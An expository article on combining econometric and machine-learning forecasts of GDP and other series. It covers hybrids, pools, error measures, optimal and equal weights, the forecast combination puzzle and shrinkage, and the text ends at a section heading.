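# Combining machine-learning and econometric forecasts: when the combination is more accurate than its parts

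## Econometric models, machine-learning models and the ways of combining them

Economic forecasters use past data to predict quantities such as inflation, unemployment and the growth of gross domestic product (GDP). Most of their statistical tools are either econometric models or machine-learning models. For an econometric model, the forecaster chooses the form in advance and estimates a small number of parameters. A machine-learning model is more flexible, and a fitting procedure determines most of its form from the data. Forecasters who have both kinds often combine them, and their usual evidence that the combination works is a lower average error on data that was not used to fit the models.

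A forecaster predicting US GDP growth in the next quarter could use an autoregression, which predicts growth from its own recent values, or a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The forecaster could also join the two into a single model, or run both and average their forecasts. In *The Macroeconomy as a Random Forest*, Goulet Coulombe (2020) compared an autoregression, a forest and a model that joined them on the 48 quarters from 2003 to 2014. The joined model had smaller errors than the autoregression but slightly larger errors than the forest.

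### The models

An autoregression with four lags has the form

$$y_t = c + \phi_1 y_{t-1} + \phi_2 y_{t-2} + \phi_3 y_{t-3} + \phi_4 y_{t-4} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $y_t$ is growth in quarter $t$ and $\varepsilon_t$ is the part the model leaves unexplained. It has five coefficients. That economy matters because US quarterly GDP data go back only to the late 1940s and give about 300 observations.

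A factor model adds information from many other series. FRED-QD, a public database at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, holds 248 US economic and financial series, too many to include individually in a regression. Many of them rise and fall together, so the forecaster can use a few weighted combinations of them, called factors, instead. The first two factors explain about 30% of the variation in FRED-QD, and the first four explain 41%. The forecaster regresses growth on the factors and on lagged growth. A dynamic factor model also assumes that the factors follow an autoregression (*Bridging Dynamic Factor Models and Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Nowcasting GDP*, 2024).

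Most machine-learning models in this literature are based on regression trees. A tree sorts past observations into groups using a series of yes-or-no tests, then forecasts the average outcome in the group where the new observation falls. Martínez and Frías (2026), in *Automated univariate time series forecasting with regression trees*, give an artificial quarterly series that cycles through values of about 10, 20, 5 and 15. Three splits on the previous value are enough to reproduce it. The tree predicts 15 after a value below 7.5, 20 after a value between 7.5 and 13, 10 after a value between 13 and 17, and 4.9 after a value above 17.

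A random forest grows many such trees and averages their predictions. Each tree is fitted to a random sample of the data, and each split considers only a random subset of the variables. Boosting fits trees in sequence. It starts with a small tree, fits another small tree to the residuals (the errors that remain), adds a fraction of the second tree's predictions to those of the first, and repeats this many times.

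A neural network forms weighted sums of its inputs, passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, and combines the results into a forecast, often after several such layers. Networks can have a great many parameters and need more tuning than forests, as Athey and Imbens (2019) point out in *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About*. Their forecasts can also change with the random numbers used to start the training. For this reason, in *From Many Models, One*, Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li (2025) combined many networks of one type to forecast US GDP growth instead of choosing among them, and cut the average squared error relative to the individual networks.

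### Why the two families err differently

An ordinary autoregression applies the same coefficients in booms and slumps. It can react to a turn in the economy only after the turn has shown up in the lagged values. Goulet Coulombe found that the autoregression followed the 2008 rise in US unemployment with a delay.

A forest can represent a change of behaviour between expansion and recession, but it uses data inefficiently when a relationship is linear. A linear model needs only one slope coefficient, while a tree approximates the line with a series of steps and estimates each step from part of the data. In Goulet Coulombe's simulations, the forest did poorly on series that followed a two-lag autoregression, with both 150 and 300 observations. On series that switched between two regimes with different averages, the autoregression did badly and the forest did nearly as well as a model built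 for that kind of switching. Real macroeconomic data are often closer to the linear case. In *LGB+*, Goulet Coulombe (2026) describes a forest with a large panel of predictors losing to a four-lag autoregression as a familiar scene.

Forests have another limit, which follows directly from how they compute a forecast. Athey and Imbens write the prediction as

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, y_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i = 1$$

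where the $y_i$ are the outcomes in the training data and the weights $\alpha_i$ depend on how often each past observation shares a group with the new one. A weighted average of this kind always lies between the smallest and the largest past outcome. If the worst quarter in the training data had growth of −8%, no forecast can be lower than −8%.

This is a serious problem for a series with a trend. Martínez and Frías give an example in which a tree forecasts 18 for each of the next eight periods of a steadily rising series. They also ran trees on 23,000 yearly series from the M4 forecasting competition. In about 76% of these, the later values went outside the historical range. The trees' average error, relative to that of a no-change forecast, was 7.90 on the raw series. It fell to 4.02 when the trees predicted changes instead of levels wherever a statistical test indicated they should, and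 to 3.39 when they predicted deviations from the recent average.

Tree-based models have trouble predicting values outside the range of their training data. This rarely matters for GDP growth in ordinary quarters, because growth is already a rate of change and usually stays within that range. It matters in a crisis, when forecasters most need the model. Goulet Coulombe judged that a plain random forest had almost no chance of predicting the 2008 jump in unemployment well, because its training data contained nothing of that size. *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) describes joining trees to a time-series model as a way around the same problem in standard boosted trees.

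Which kind of model does better depends on the series. In two forecasting exercises in *Econometric Methods and Data Science Techniques*, Xie, Yu and Zeng (2020) found that econometric methods seemed to work better for a US index of stock-market volatility, while machine-learning methods generally did better for euro-area consumer prices. The two kinds of model go wrong in different circumstances, so their errors can partly cancel, and any gain from averaging their forecasts depends on how much they do.

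### Three ways of combining

**A residual hybrid** works in two stages. The forecaster fits an autoregression, computes its residuals, and trains a forest to predict those residuals from a wide set of variables. The final forecast is the sum of the two parts:

$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = \hat{y}^{\,\text{AR}}_{t+1} + \hat{e}^{\,\text{forest}}_{t+1}$$

The linear autoregression models persistence simply and can extrapolate beyond the historical range, while the forest models the nonlinear patterns that remain. The weakness is that the autoregression is fitted first and its full prediction is subtracted before the forest is fitted, so it can absorb variation that the forest would have explained better.

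Some hybrids avoid this by training both parts together. In *LGB+*, Goulet Coulombe changes boosting so that each step fits a small tree and a straight line in one variable to the current residuals, then keeps whichever predicts held-out observations better. The earlier *Macroeconomic Random Forest* keeps a linear regression but uses a forest to set its coefficients according to the state of the economy.

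**A hybrid with econometric factors as inputs** reverses the roles of the two kinds of model. The forecaster compresses the large panel into factors, as in a factor model, and gives them to a forest or a network in place of the raw series or alongside them. In the 2020 study, Goulet Coulombe gave the forest eight lags of five factors. He also compressed the eight lags of every variable into two summary series, since a tree would otherwise use many splits to select among individual lags.

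**A pool** leaves the models alone and combines only their finished forecasts:

$$\hat{y}^{\,\text{pool}} = w\,\hat{y}^{\,\text{AR}} + (1-w)\,\hat{y}^{\,\text{forest}}$$

With equal weights, $w$ is one half. If the autoregression predicts growth of 2% and the forest 3%, the pool predicts 2.5%. Forecasters can also estimate the weights from past errors. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports a case where a combination of a factor model and a neural network, each weighted by the inverse of its mean squared error, predicted US GDP better than either did alone. A pool can have any number of members, and one of them can be a human forecaster. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of fifty years of work, warns that averaging is unlikely to help if all the members use similar methods and much the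 same information.

Authors in this field use terms loosely, and many call a pool a hybrid. "Pooling" can also mean estimating one model on data from many countries. Fen and Undavia (2022), in *Improving Macroeconomic Model Validity and Forecasting Performance with Pooled Country Data*, trained models on about 50 countries to forecast US GDP, which in one case raised the number of observations from 211 to 2,581. The typical error of their neural network, which has about 17,000 parameters, fell from 3.46 percentage points to 2.35 one quarter ahead. A two-lag autoregression did not improve at that horizon (2.53 against 2.57). These results come from adding training data, not from averaging the forecasts of different models, so they are no evidence for pools in the sense used here.

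### Measuring the error

Two measures dominate. For $n$ forecasts $\hat{y}_t$ of outcomes $y_t$, the root mean squared error (RMSE) and the mean absolute error (MAE) are

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(y_t-\hat{y}_t)^2} \qquad\qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\lvert y_t-\hat{y}_t\rvert$$

Both are in the units of the forecast, here percentage points of growth. The RMSE gives large misses extra weight because it squares the errors. The invented figures below cover four quarters, two models and their equal-weight pool.

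| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual growth | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 | | |
| Model A | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model B | 1.8 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 1.51 |
| Pool | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.83 | 1.07 |

Model A is off by one point every time. Model B is nearly perfect for three quarters and then is off by three points in the slump. B has a lower MAE than A but a higher RMSE. The pool's MAE is slightly lower than B's, and its RMSE falls between those of the two models.

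Studies often divide a model's RMSE by that of a simple autoregression. A ratio of 0.89 means that the model's RMSE is 11% lower than the autoregression's, and a ratio above 1 means that the autoregression was more accurate.

### Tests on past data and forecasts made in advance

A flexible model can fit its training data almost perfectly and still predict badly, so the relevant errors are out-of-sample errors, which come from observations not used to estimate or choose the model. To produce them, researchers usually estimate the model on data up to some date, forecast the next quarter, move the date forward and repeat.

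An expanding window keeps the starting point fixed, so the training data grow over time. Goulet Coulombe used data from 1961 onwards for every forecast and re-estimated the models every two years. A rolling window keeps the length fixed, say at ten years, and drops the oldest quarter as a new one comes in. It adapts faster when the economy changes, but its estimates are noisier. In the same study's simulations, a rolling autoregression was among the best models one quarter ahead on series with a sudden break, but the short window made its estimates unstable on series with no break.

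A test of this kind is still retrospective, and the researcher knows things that a forecaster at the time did not. Some series come out late, and careful researchers allow for the delay. In *LGB+*, Goulet Coulombe moved 37 such series by one quarter so that no forecast used a figure before its publication. Revisions are harder to deal with because statistical agencies change their GDP figures for years after the first release, so a test on today's database may train the model on numbers that did not exist at the time of the forecast. It also matters which estimate of GDP growth the model is meant to predict. *Understanding the Great Recession Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020) used both the third official estimate of US growth and the most recent one as targets.

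A forecast published before the outcome has none of these advantages. Fen and Undavia compared their models with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has long collected such forecasts for the US economy. Five quarters ahead, their best model had an RMSE of 2.60, against 2.65 for the survey's median forecast. But they scored their models on data as they stood in 2020, while the survey's participants had only the figures available at the time. Because of this difference, the gap of 0.05 is only weak evidence that the model is more accurate.

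### Two standards of success

A combination can be more accurate than its average component or, by a higher standard, more accurate than its best one. The lower standard suits a forecaster who has no idea which model is better and would otherwise pick one at random, while the higher suits one who already has a good way of telling which model to trust. Wang and colleagues use the lower standard when they write that combining improves forecasts on average relative to the constituent models. In theory, some weights can make a combination at least as accurate as its best member, but they require unbiased forecasts and exact knowledge of how the members' errors vary together, which in practice the forecaster has to estimate.

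The GDP example from the beginning shows the difference. One quarter ahead, Goulet Coulombe's residual hybrid had an RMSE of 0.89 relative to the four-lag autoregression, and the forest with the same inputs had 0.86. Since the autoregression's relative RMSE is 1, the two components average 0.93, though this is approximate because the hybrid's linear part has only two lags. The hybrid was therefore more accurate than the average of its components but less accurate than the forest.

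The answer also depends on what counts as a component. That forest is itself a hybrid, because its inputs already included factors. It beat both of its nearest components, a factor-augmented autoregression (1.02) and a forest on the raw series (0.94). The compressed lags that it also received probably explain part of its advantage.

A combination can be more accurate than both an econometric model and a machine-learning model in one period but not in another. From 2007 to 2019, the *LGB+* hybrid predicted US GDP one quarter ahead with an RMSE 0.91 times that of an autoregression, while the ratio for ordinary boosted trees was 1.02. From 2022 to early 2025, the ratios were 1.07 for the hybrid and 1.40 for the boosted trees, so the autoregression was the most accurate of the three. A forecaster who had dropped the autoregression because of the earlier results would have made larger errors in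 the later period.

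## When an average of two forecasts beats the better one

The simplest combination is the mean of two forecasts. Its error is the mean of their errors, so when one forecast is too high and the other too low, part of the error cancels. The combination's mean squared error is never larger than the average of the two forecasts' mean squared errors. Beating the better forecast is harder, and depends on how much the two differ in accuracy and how strongly their errors are correlated.

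### The condition for equal weights

Suppose that both forecasts are unbiased, which means that their errors average zero over time. The RMSE of each forecast is then the standard deviation of its error. Let the better forecast's error $e_1$ have standard deviation $\sigma$, let the worse one's error $e_2$ have standard deviation $r\sigma$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors. The variance of the pool's error is

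$$\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}\right)=\frac{\sigma^2+r^2\sigma^2+2\rho r\sigma^2}{4}$$

The pool is more accurate than the better forecast if this is below $\sigma^2$, which simplifies to

$$r^2+2\rho r<3 \qquad\text{or}\qquad r<\sqrt{3+\rho^2}-\rho$$

When the two forecasts' errors are uncorrelated, their average is more accurate than the better forecast as long as the worse forecast's RMSE is less than 1.73 times the better one's. The limit drops to 1.30 at a correlation of 0.5 and to 1.05 at 0.9. At a correlation of 1, the errors always have the same sign, so the average cannot be more accurate than the better forecast.

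If two forecasts have error standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error variance of their average is (1 + 1.44 + 1.2)/4 = 0.91. Its RMSE is 0.954, almost 5% below that of the better forecast. At a correlation of 0.9, the variance is (1 + 1.44 + 2.16)/4 = 1.15 and the RMSE is 1.072, so the better forecast alone is more accurate. The break-even correlation for this pair is 0.65. If the errors are normally distributed, the MAE is about 0.80 times the RMSE for both forecasts and their average, so the average beats the better forecast on MAE under the same conditions.

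Forecast errors are often highly correlated in macroeconomics because some shocks take every forecaster by surprise. *Combining Forecasts* (Elliott and Liao, 2025) splits each forecast error into a shock that all forecasters miss and a part specific to that forecast. If the shock has a variance of 1 and each of two models adds unrelated noise with a variance of 0.5, the errors have a correlation of 0.67. Averaging the two forecasts halves the variance of the noise but doesn't reduce the shock, so the RMSE falls only from 1.22 to 1.12.

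Averaging also fails when the better forecast contains all the useful information in the worse one. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with two forecasts of a variable $y$. One comes from the true model, a regression of $y$ on $x$, and the other is a constant fitted to past data. The constant's error is the regression's error plus the movement in $y$ that $x$ explains. If $x$ explains half the variance of $y$, then $r$ is 1.41, $\rho$ is 0.71 and $r^2+2\rho r$ is 4. In a long sample, the average's mean squared error is then 25% higher than the regression's.

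Qian and colleagues use the term "combining for adaptation" for cases where a pool can at most match its best member, and the forecaster doesn't know which member that is. In "combining for improvement", the models leave out different things, so a pool can be more accurate than any of them. Combining an autoregression with a forest that uses many predictors could fall into either category. If the forest captures persistence as well as the autoregression does, including the autoregression only adds noise.

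### What bias does

A forecast's mean squared error is the variance of its error plus the square of its bias. The bias of the average is the average of the two forecasts' biases, so how bias affects the comparison with the better forecast depends on whether the two biases have the same sign.

In the example with a correlation of 0.5, if the better forecast is unbiased and the worse one is too high by $b$ on average, the pool's mean squared error is $0.91+b^2/4$. The pool is then less accurate than the better forecast when $b$ exceeds 0.6. If both forecasts are too high by 0.6 on average, so is the pool. Its RMSE is 1.127 against 1.166 for the better forecast, a gain of 3%, compared with 5% when neither forecast is biased. If one is 0.6 too high and the other 0.6 too low, the biases cancel and the pool's RMSE is 0.954, 18% below the better forecast's.

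The threshold also works for biased forecasts if we define $r$ as the ratio of the two RMSEs and replace the correlation with the average product of the errors divided by the product of the RMSEs. The condition is then exact for any set of past errors.

The data that started this literature easily meet this condition. In 1969 Bates and Granger published the monthly errors of two sets of forecasts of airline passenger miles for 1953, and Liu and Vasnev (2026) reprint them in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*. One set came from exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives recent ones more weight, and had a mean squared error of 196. The other came from a Box–Jenkins model, a relative of the autoregression, and had a mean squared error of 188. The average of the two forecasts had a mean squared error of 150. Here $r$ is 1.02, the adjusted correlation is 0.56, and $r^2+2\rho r$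 is 2.2. The two errors had opposite signs in five of the twelve months.

Goulet Coulombe's comparisons of US GDP forecasts are less favourable to averaging. In the 2020 study, the autoregression's RMSE was 1.16 times that of the forest with factors, so an equal-weight pool of the two would have beaten the forest only if the correlation between their errors was below 0.71. In the later *LGB+* study, boosted trees and an autoregression were almost equally accurate from 2007 to 2019, and a pool would have beaten the better forecast at any correlation below 0.96. From 2022 to early 2025, the trees' RMSE was 1.40 times the autoregression's, and the correlation would have had to be below 0.37.

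### The Bates–Granger weights

Equal weights ignore the difference in accuracy. Bates and Granger asked which weights minimise the variance of the pool's error. With a weight $w$ on the first forecast and $1-w$ on the second, the variance is

$$w^2\sigma_1^2+(1-w)^2\sigma_2^2+2w(1-w)\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the optimal weight, and substituting it back gives the smallest variance that any fixed weight can reach:

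$$w^*=\frac{\sigma_2^2-\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}
\qquad\qquad
V^*=\frac{\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2(1-\rho^2)}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

For the forecasts with standard deviations of 1 and 1.2, the results are:

| Correlation | RMSE, equal weights | Optimal weight on the better forecast | RMSE, optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.781 | 0.59 | 0.768 |
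| 0.5 | 0.954 | 0.68 | 0.933 |
| 0.9 | 1.072 | 1.29 | 0.988 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the optimal weights lower the RMSE by a further 2%, less than half the average's improvement over the better forecast.

At a correlation of 0.9, the worse forecast gets a weight of −0.29. Because the correlation is so strong, both forecasts are probably too high when the worse one is above the better one, so the pooled forecast should be below both. If the better forecast is 2% and the worse one 3%, the pooled forecast is 1.7%. The worse forecast's weight is negative when the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, which is 0.83 here.

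For more than two forecasts, the optimal weights are $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}/(\mathbf{1}'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1})$, where $\Sigma$ is the matrix of error variances and covariances and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. With ten forecasts, $\Sigma$ has 55 different entries.

### The forecast combination puzzle

If the variances and correlations of the forecast errors are known, optimal weights are at least as accurate as equal weights. In practice, forecasters have to estimate these variances and correlations from past errors, and equal weights are then often more accurate. Stock and Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004, after comparing forecasts of output growth in seven countries. In a later study that Wang and colleagues describe, Genre and co-authors tried many weighting schemes on forecasts of GDP growth and unemployment, and few were more accurate than the simple average.

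The standard explanation is sampling error in the weights. The variance of the pool's error at any weight $w$ is

$$V(w)=V^*+(w-w^*)^2D$$

where $D$ is the variance of the difference between the two errors. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, $D$ is 1.24. Equal weights miss the optimum by 0.18, which adds about 0.039 to the variance. An estimated weight misses it by a different amount in each sample. If it is right on average and has a standard error $s$, it adds $s^2D$. Estimating the weight therefore pays only if its standard error is smaller than the distance between the optimal weight and one half.

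Under ideal conditions, with stable variances and errors unrelated over time, $s^2D$ is about $V^*/T$, where $T$ is the number of past forecasts. In the example, this falls below 0.039 when $T$ reaches 23, or nearly six years of quarterly forecasts. For a closer pair, with standard deviations of 1 and 1.1, it takes more than 80 forecasts. According to the formula that Elliott and Liao use, estimating the weights for $m$ members adds $(m-1)/T$ times the mean squared error at the optimal weights, so each further member increases the error from estimation.

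Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, supported this explanation with simulations and a reanalysis of an earlier study by Stock and Watson. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, repeated one of the simulation designs a million times for each setting. In that design, the series follows an autoregression with two lags. One forecast uses only the latest value and the other only the value before it. Both use the true autocorrelations, so only the weight has to be estimated, from 30 observations.

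When the two lags had the same coefficient, the forecasts were equally accurate and the best weight was one half. Estimating the weight instead typically raised the error variance by 3 to 4%, about what the $1/T$ rule predicts. With both coefficients at 0.4, for instance, the variance was 1.032 with equal weights and 1.067 with estimated ones.

The simulations also include cases where estimating the weights helps. With coefficients of 0.5 and −0.8, the equal-weight pool had an error variance of 1.77, worse than the better forecast's 1.69. The estimated optimal weights lowered it to 1.67. In the most unequal case, with a second coefficient of −0.9, they cut the pool's error variance by about 15%. These results do not support equal weights for forecasts that differ greatly in accuracy.

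Smith and Wallis also recommended ignoring the correlations and weighting each forecast in proportion to the inverse of its mean squared error. In the example, this gives the better forecast a weight of 0.59 at any correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, the RMSE is 0.938, compared with 0.933 for the optimal weights and 0.954 for equal weights, and the weight varies much less from sample to sample than one estimated with the full formula. In the simulations with equally accurate forecasts, this method lost far less accuracy than estimating the full formula. However, the combination is still less accurate than the better forecast when the two are very similar, with an RMSE of 1.055 at a correlation of 0.9.

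In their theory, Claeskens and colleagues treat the weight as random from the start. Forecasters usually estimate the weights from the same data as the models, so the weight can be correlated with the forecasts. The pool can then be biased even if its members are not, and the bias equals the covariance between the weight and the difference between the two forecasts. If the weight is independent of the forecasts, this bias disappears but the extra variance $s^2D$ remains. Either way, the usual proof that the optimal pool is at least as accurate as its best member fails, because it assumes fixed weights. In the simulations, the bias was negligible and nearly all the loss of accuracy came from the extra variance.

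### Breaks and members of similar quality

The calculation so far assumes that the models' past accuracy is a fair guide to their future accuracy. Suppose that the two models in the example swap standard deviations after the forecaster has settled on a weight of 0.68 for the first, so that the first now has the standard deviation of 1.2. The pool's RMSE rises to 1.013, which is worse than the second model alone. The RMSE of an equal-weight pool stays at 0.954.

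Forecast rankings can change over time. For example, the *LGB+* hybrid lost its lead over the autoregression after 2022. Estimating the combination weights over a rolling window lets them adapt to such changes, but it increases their sampling error.

In many pools, the forecasts are so alike that unequal weights would gain little. Equal weights are exactly optimal if the sum of a forecast's error variance and its error covariances with the other forecasts is the same for every forecast. Two equally accurate forecasts always meet this condition, whatever their correlation. Feng, Huang and colleagues call it the "Golden Criterion" in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) and say that earlier work missed it, but Elliott and Liao trace it to a 2016 textbook by Elliott and Timmermann.

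Elliott and Liao checked how close real forecasts come to this, using predictions of US GDP in the Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2019. After they removed an estimate of the common shock, the errors of every pair of forecasters were positively correlated, and most pairs had similar variances. They then formed 6,648 groups of three forecasters. Equal weights beat estimated optimal weights out of sample in about half the groups.

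They also drew covariance matrices at random, keeping those with equal variances, no negative correlations and no negative optimal weights. For the vast majority of these matrices, the optimal weights would have reduced mean squared error by less than 5% relative to equal weights, even if they were known exactly. With seven members and 100 past forecasts, having to estimate the weights raises expected mean squared error by 6%, which is more than nearly all of these gains. With 200 past forecasts, the increase still exceeded about 90% of them.

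The puzzle may arise partly from how researchers choose and report their examples. Qian and colleagues point out that forecasters usually discard poor models before combining the rest, which leaves models of similar quality and favours equal weights. They also suspect publication bias, since researchers have little reason to emphasise the simple average when it does badly. They think the simple average is not robust in general, because adding a poor or redundant forecast can change its accuracy a great deal.

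### Why tests seldom separate two pools

*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) offers a different explanation. Researchers usually test whether a new weighting scheme's advantage over equal weights could be due to chance, for example with the Diebold–Mariano test. When both combinations use the same forecasts, these tests have little power, so they often miss a real difference.

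This is because the variance $V(w)$ rises with the square of the distance from $w^*$, so the curve is nearly flat around the optimum and quite different weights give similar errors. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, weights of 0.50 and 0.68 give mean squared errors that differ by 0.039. If the errors are normal and independent over time, the expected difference would reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance, only after about 350 forecasts. That is almost 90 years of quarterly data, and it assumes that the forecaster already knows the optimal weight.

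Frazier and colleagues simulated such tests with two models, using half of each sample for estimation and half for evaluation. When the true optimal weight was 0.25, the test rejected equal weights less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000 observations. When equal weights were optimal, it almost never rejected them, although a test at the 5% level should do so about one time in twenty. This happens because the test statistic does not follow the normal distribution that researchers assume.

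This explains why studies so rarely find estimated weights significantly better than equal weights, but not why equal weights often have the lower error. The best explanation for that is still sampling error in the estimated weights.

Frazier and colleagues propose estimating the models' parameters and the weights in one step, so that the models fit the data well together, not just individually. They show that this removes the puzzle in large samples, except in trivial cases, and in an example using daily S&P 500 returns. The result is a hybrid, since its parts are trained together. The method requires access to the models themselves, which rules out survey forecasts, and it may be hard to apply to a random forest, which has no small set of parameters to adjust.

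### Constraining and shrinking the weights

Most recent work keeps the two-step procedure but constrains the weights. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (Zou, Vasnev and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual constraints. If the individual forecasts are unbiased, requiring the weights to sum to one keeps the combination unbiased. If the weights instead sum to 0.9 and growth is 3%, the shortfall alone produces an error of 0.3 percentage points, which persists as long as growth stays high.

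Zou and colleagues note that ruling out negative weights, when the weights must also sum to one, is equivalent to using the unconstrained formula with smaller variances and covariances. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the constraint changes the worse forecast's weight from −0.29 to zero. The unconstrained formula would give the same answer if the covariance were 1.00 instead of 1.08 and the worse forecast's variance were 1.28 instead of 1.44. The constraint avoids a weight that depends heavily on the estimated correlation, and it raises the RMSE only slightly, from 0.988 to 1.

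Shrinkage moves the estimated weight part of the way towards one half:

$$w_\lambda=\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda+(1-\lambda)\hat{w}$$

If the estimate is right on average and independent of the new errors, the best degree of shrinkage is

$$\lambda=\frac{s^2}{s^2+(w^*-\tfrac{1}{2})^2}$$

In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.53 with 20 past forecasts and a correlation of 0.5. The shrunken weight, a compromise between equal weights and the fully estimated weight, has an expected RMSE of 0.944, compared with 0.954 for equal weights and 0.956 for the fully estimated weight. In practice the forecaster must also estimate $\lambda$, which reduces the gain.

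Feng and colleagues found a case of this in real data. They forecast the return on US stocks in excess of the Treasury bill rate from 13 predictors, using data for 1996 to 2019. They estimated optimal weights on one period and chose $\lambda$ on a later one. One month ahead, the shrunken weights reduced the mean squared error by up to 5.4% relative to the historical average return, depending on the sample split. Equal weights and optimal weights could both do worse than the historical average at that horizon.

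The estimated $\lambda$ was close to 1 at short horizons and fell as the horizon lengthened. A version of the optimal weights that corrects for bias and emphasises recent data did best at horizons of one and two years. Extending the data to the end of 2024 reduced the gains from shrinkage.

Shrinkage can also pull the weights towards a target other than equality. The method in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (Su, Guo and Zhang, 2026) pulls them towards values based on past accuracy and also reduces the weight of any current forecast far from the consensus. It beat the paper's benchmarks on Walmart sales and on the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Su and colleagues acknowledge that an unusual forecast may contain information that the others lack. The method could therefore give too little weight to a useful forecast in a pool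 with only one machine-learning member, whose forecasts will sometimes differ from the others for good reason.

### Discarding members

Elliott and Liao looked for the situations in which equal weights perform worst relative to optimal weights, under the restrictions described above of equal variances, no negative correlations and no negative optimal weights. In the worst cases, the optimal weights were equal for some forecasts and zero for the rest. So when optimal weights have a large advantage under these restrictions, it comes from discarding forecasts, and fine differences among the remaining weights matter little.

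This suggests a simple method, which is to average the forecasts in each possible subset and use the subset whose average had the lowest past error. Elliott and Liao tested it in simulations with 100 past forecasts. The table gives the mean squared errors they found for six members when the common shock and the members' own errors each have a variance of 1.

| Covariance matrix | Optimal weights, known | Optimal weights, estimated | Equal weights | Best past subset |
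|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, two members worth keeping | 1.500 | 1.578 | 1.687 | 1.525 |
| Worst case, five members worth keeping | 1.200 | 1.265 | 1.223 | 1.258 |
| Random, no negative optimal weights | 1.430 | 1.506 | 1.454 | 1.486 |
| Random, negative optimal weights allowed | 1.353 | 1.425 | 1.497 | 1.488 |

Choosing a subset helps most in the design where only two of the six members are worth keeping and the other four are nearly copies of one another. Elliott and Liao consider such a pool unlikely, since a forecaster would notice the copies and remove them. But a pool of one autoregression and five versions of the same forest could come close to it, and equal weights would give the forests five sixths of the total weight.

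Equal weights are best in the second and third rows. In the last row, estimating the optimal weights in full is best, so the case for simple averages depends partly on the assumption that no forecast should have a negative weight.

A forecaster can also trim the forecasts themselves, dropping the highest and lowest before averaging. This protects the average from an extreme prediction but requires at least three forecasts. Wang and colleagues report that trimmed means are most attractive when the individual forecasts vary widely.

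### Correcting the pooled forecast

Liu and Vasnev leave the weights unchanged and examine the errors of the combined forecast. In the airline example, the correlation between one month's error and the next is about 0.54. Adding half of the last error to the next forecast lowers the mean squared error from 150 to 103, a larger improvement than averaging gave.

They applied the same correction to the mean one-quarter-ahead forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. It also helped combinations with estimated weights. For six forecasters of unemployment, the optimally weighted combination had a mean squared error 3% above that of the uncorrected simple mean. After correction, its error was 41% below that benchmark, and the corrected simple mean's was 49% below.

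A forecaster could not have obtained these gains at the time, because the correction needs the error for the current quarter, and the official figure for that quarter is not yet out when participants answer the survey. Liu and Vasnev therefore repeated the exercise for the mean forecast, replacing that error with either an estimate based on the participants' own predictions for the current quarter or the latest error that a forecaster could have observed. The table shows the RMSE relative to the uncorrected mean when half the error is added back. The data run to mid-2025 and exclude 2020 to 2022.

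| | Current quarter's actual error | Estimated error | Latest observable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| GDP | 0.85 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Industrial production | 0.85 | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Consumer prices | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.15 |

Correcting with the estimated error improved only the unemployment forecast. Correcting with the latest observable error made all four forecasts worse. Smaller corrections did less harm, but over the full period the best of them improved the unemployment forecast by only about 1% and the other three forecasts hardly at all.

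## The error of an average forecast and the average of the models' errors

Papers that compare groups of models often report a "mean" or "median" for each group, which can refer to any of four numbers. Researchers can take the mean or median of the models' forecasts and then score the result, or they can score each model separately and then take the mean or median of the scores. The first method measures the accuracy of the combined forecast, while the second measures how accurate the models are when used one at a time.

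The table takes the four invented quarters from the earlier example, with Models A and B, and adds a third model.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual growth | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 | | |
| Model A | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model B | 1.8 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 1.51 |
| Model C | 3.6 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 2.10 | 2.20 |
| Mean forecast | 2.8 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
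| Median forecast | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.50 | 1.73 |
| Mean of the models' errors | | | | | 1.32 | 1.57 |
| Median of the models' errors | | | | | 1.00 | 1.51 |

With the same models and the same data, the MAE can range from 1.00 to 1.50. A reader who sees only "median: 1.00" could easily mistake it for the MAE of the median forecast, which is 1.50.

### Why the mean forecast is never worse than the average model

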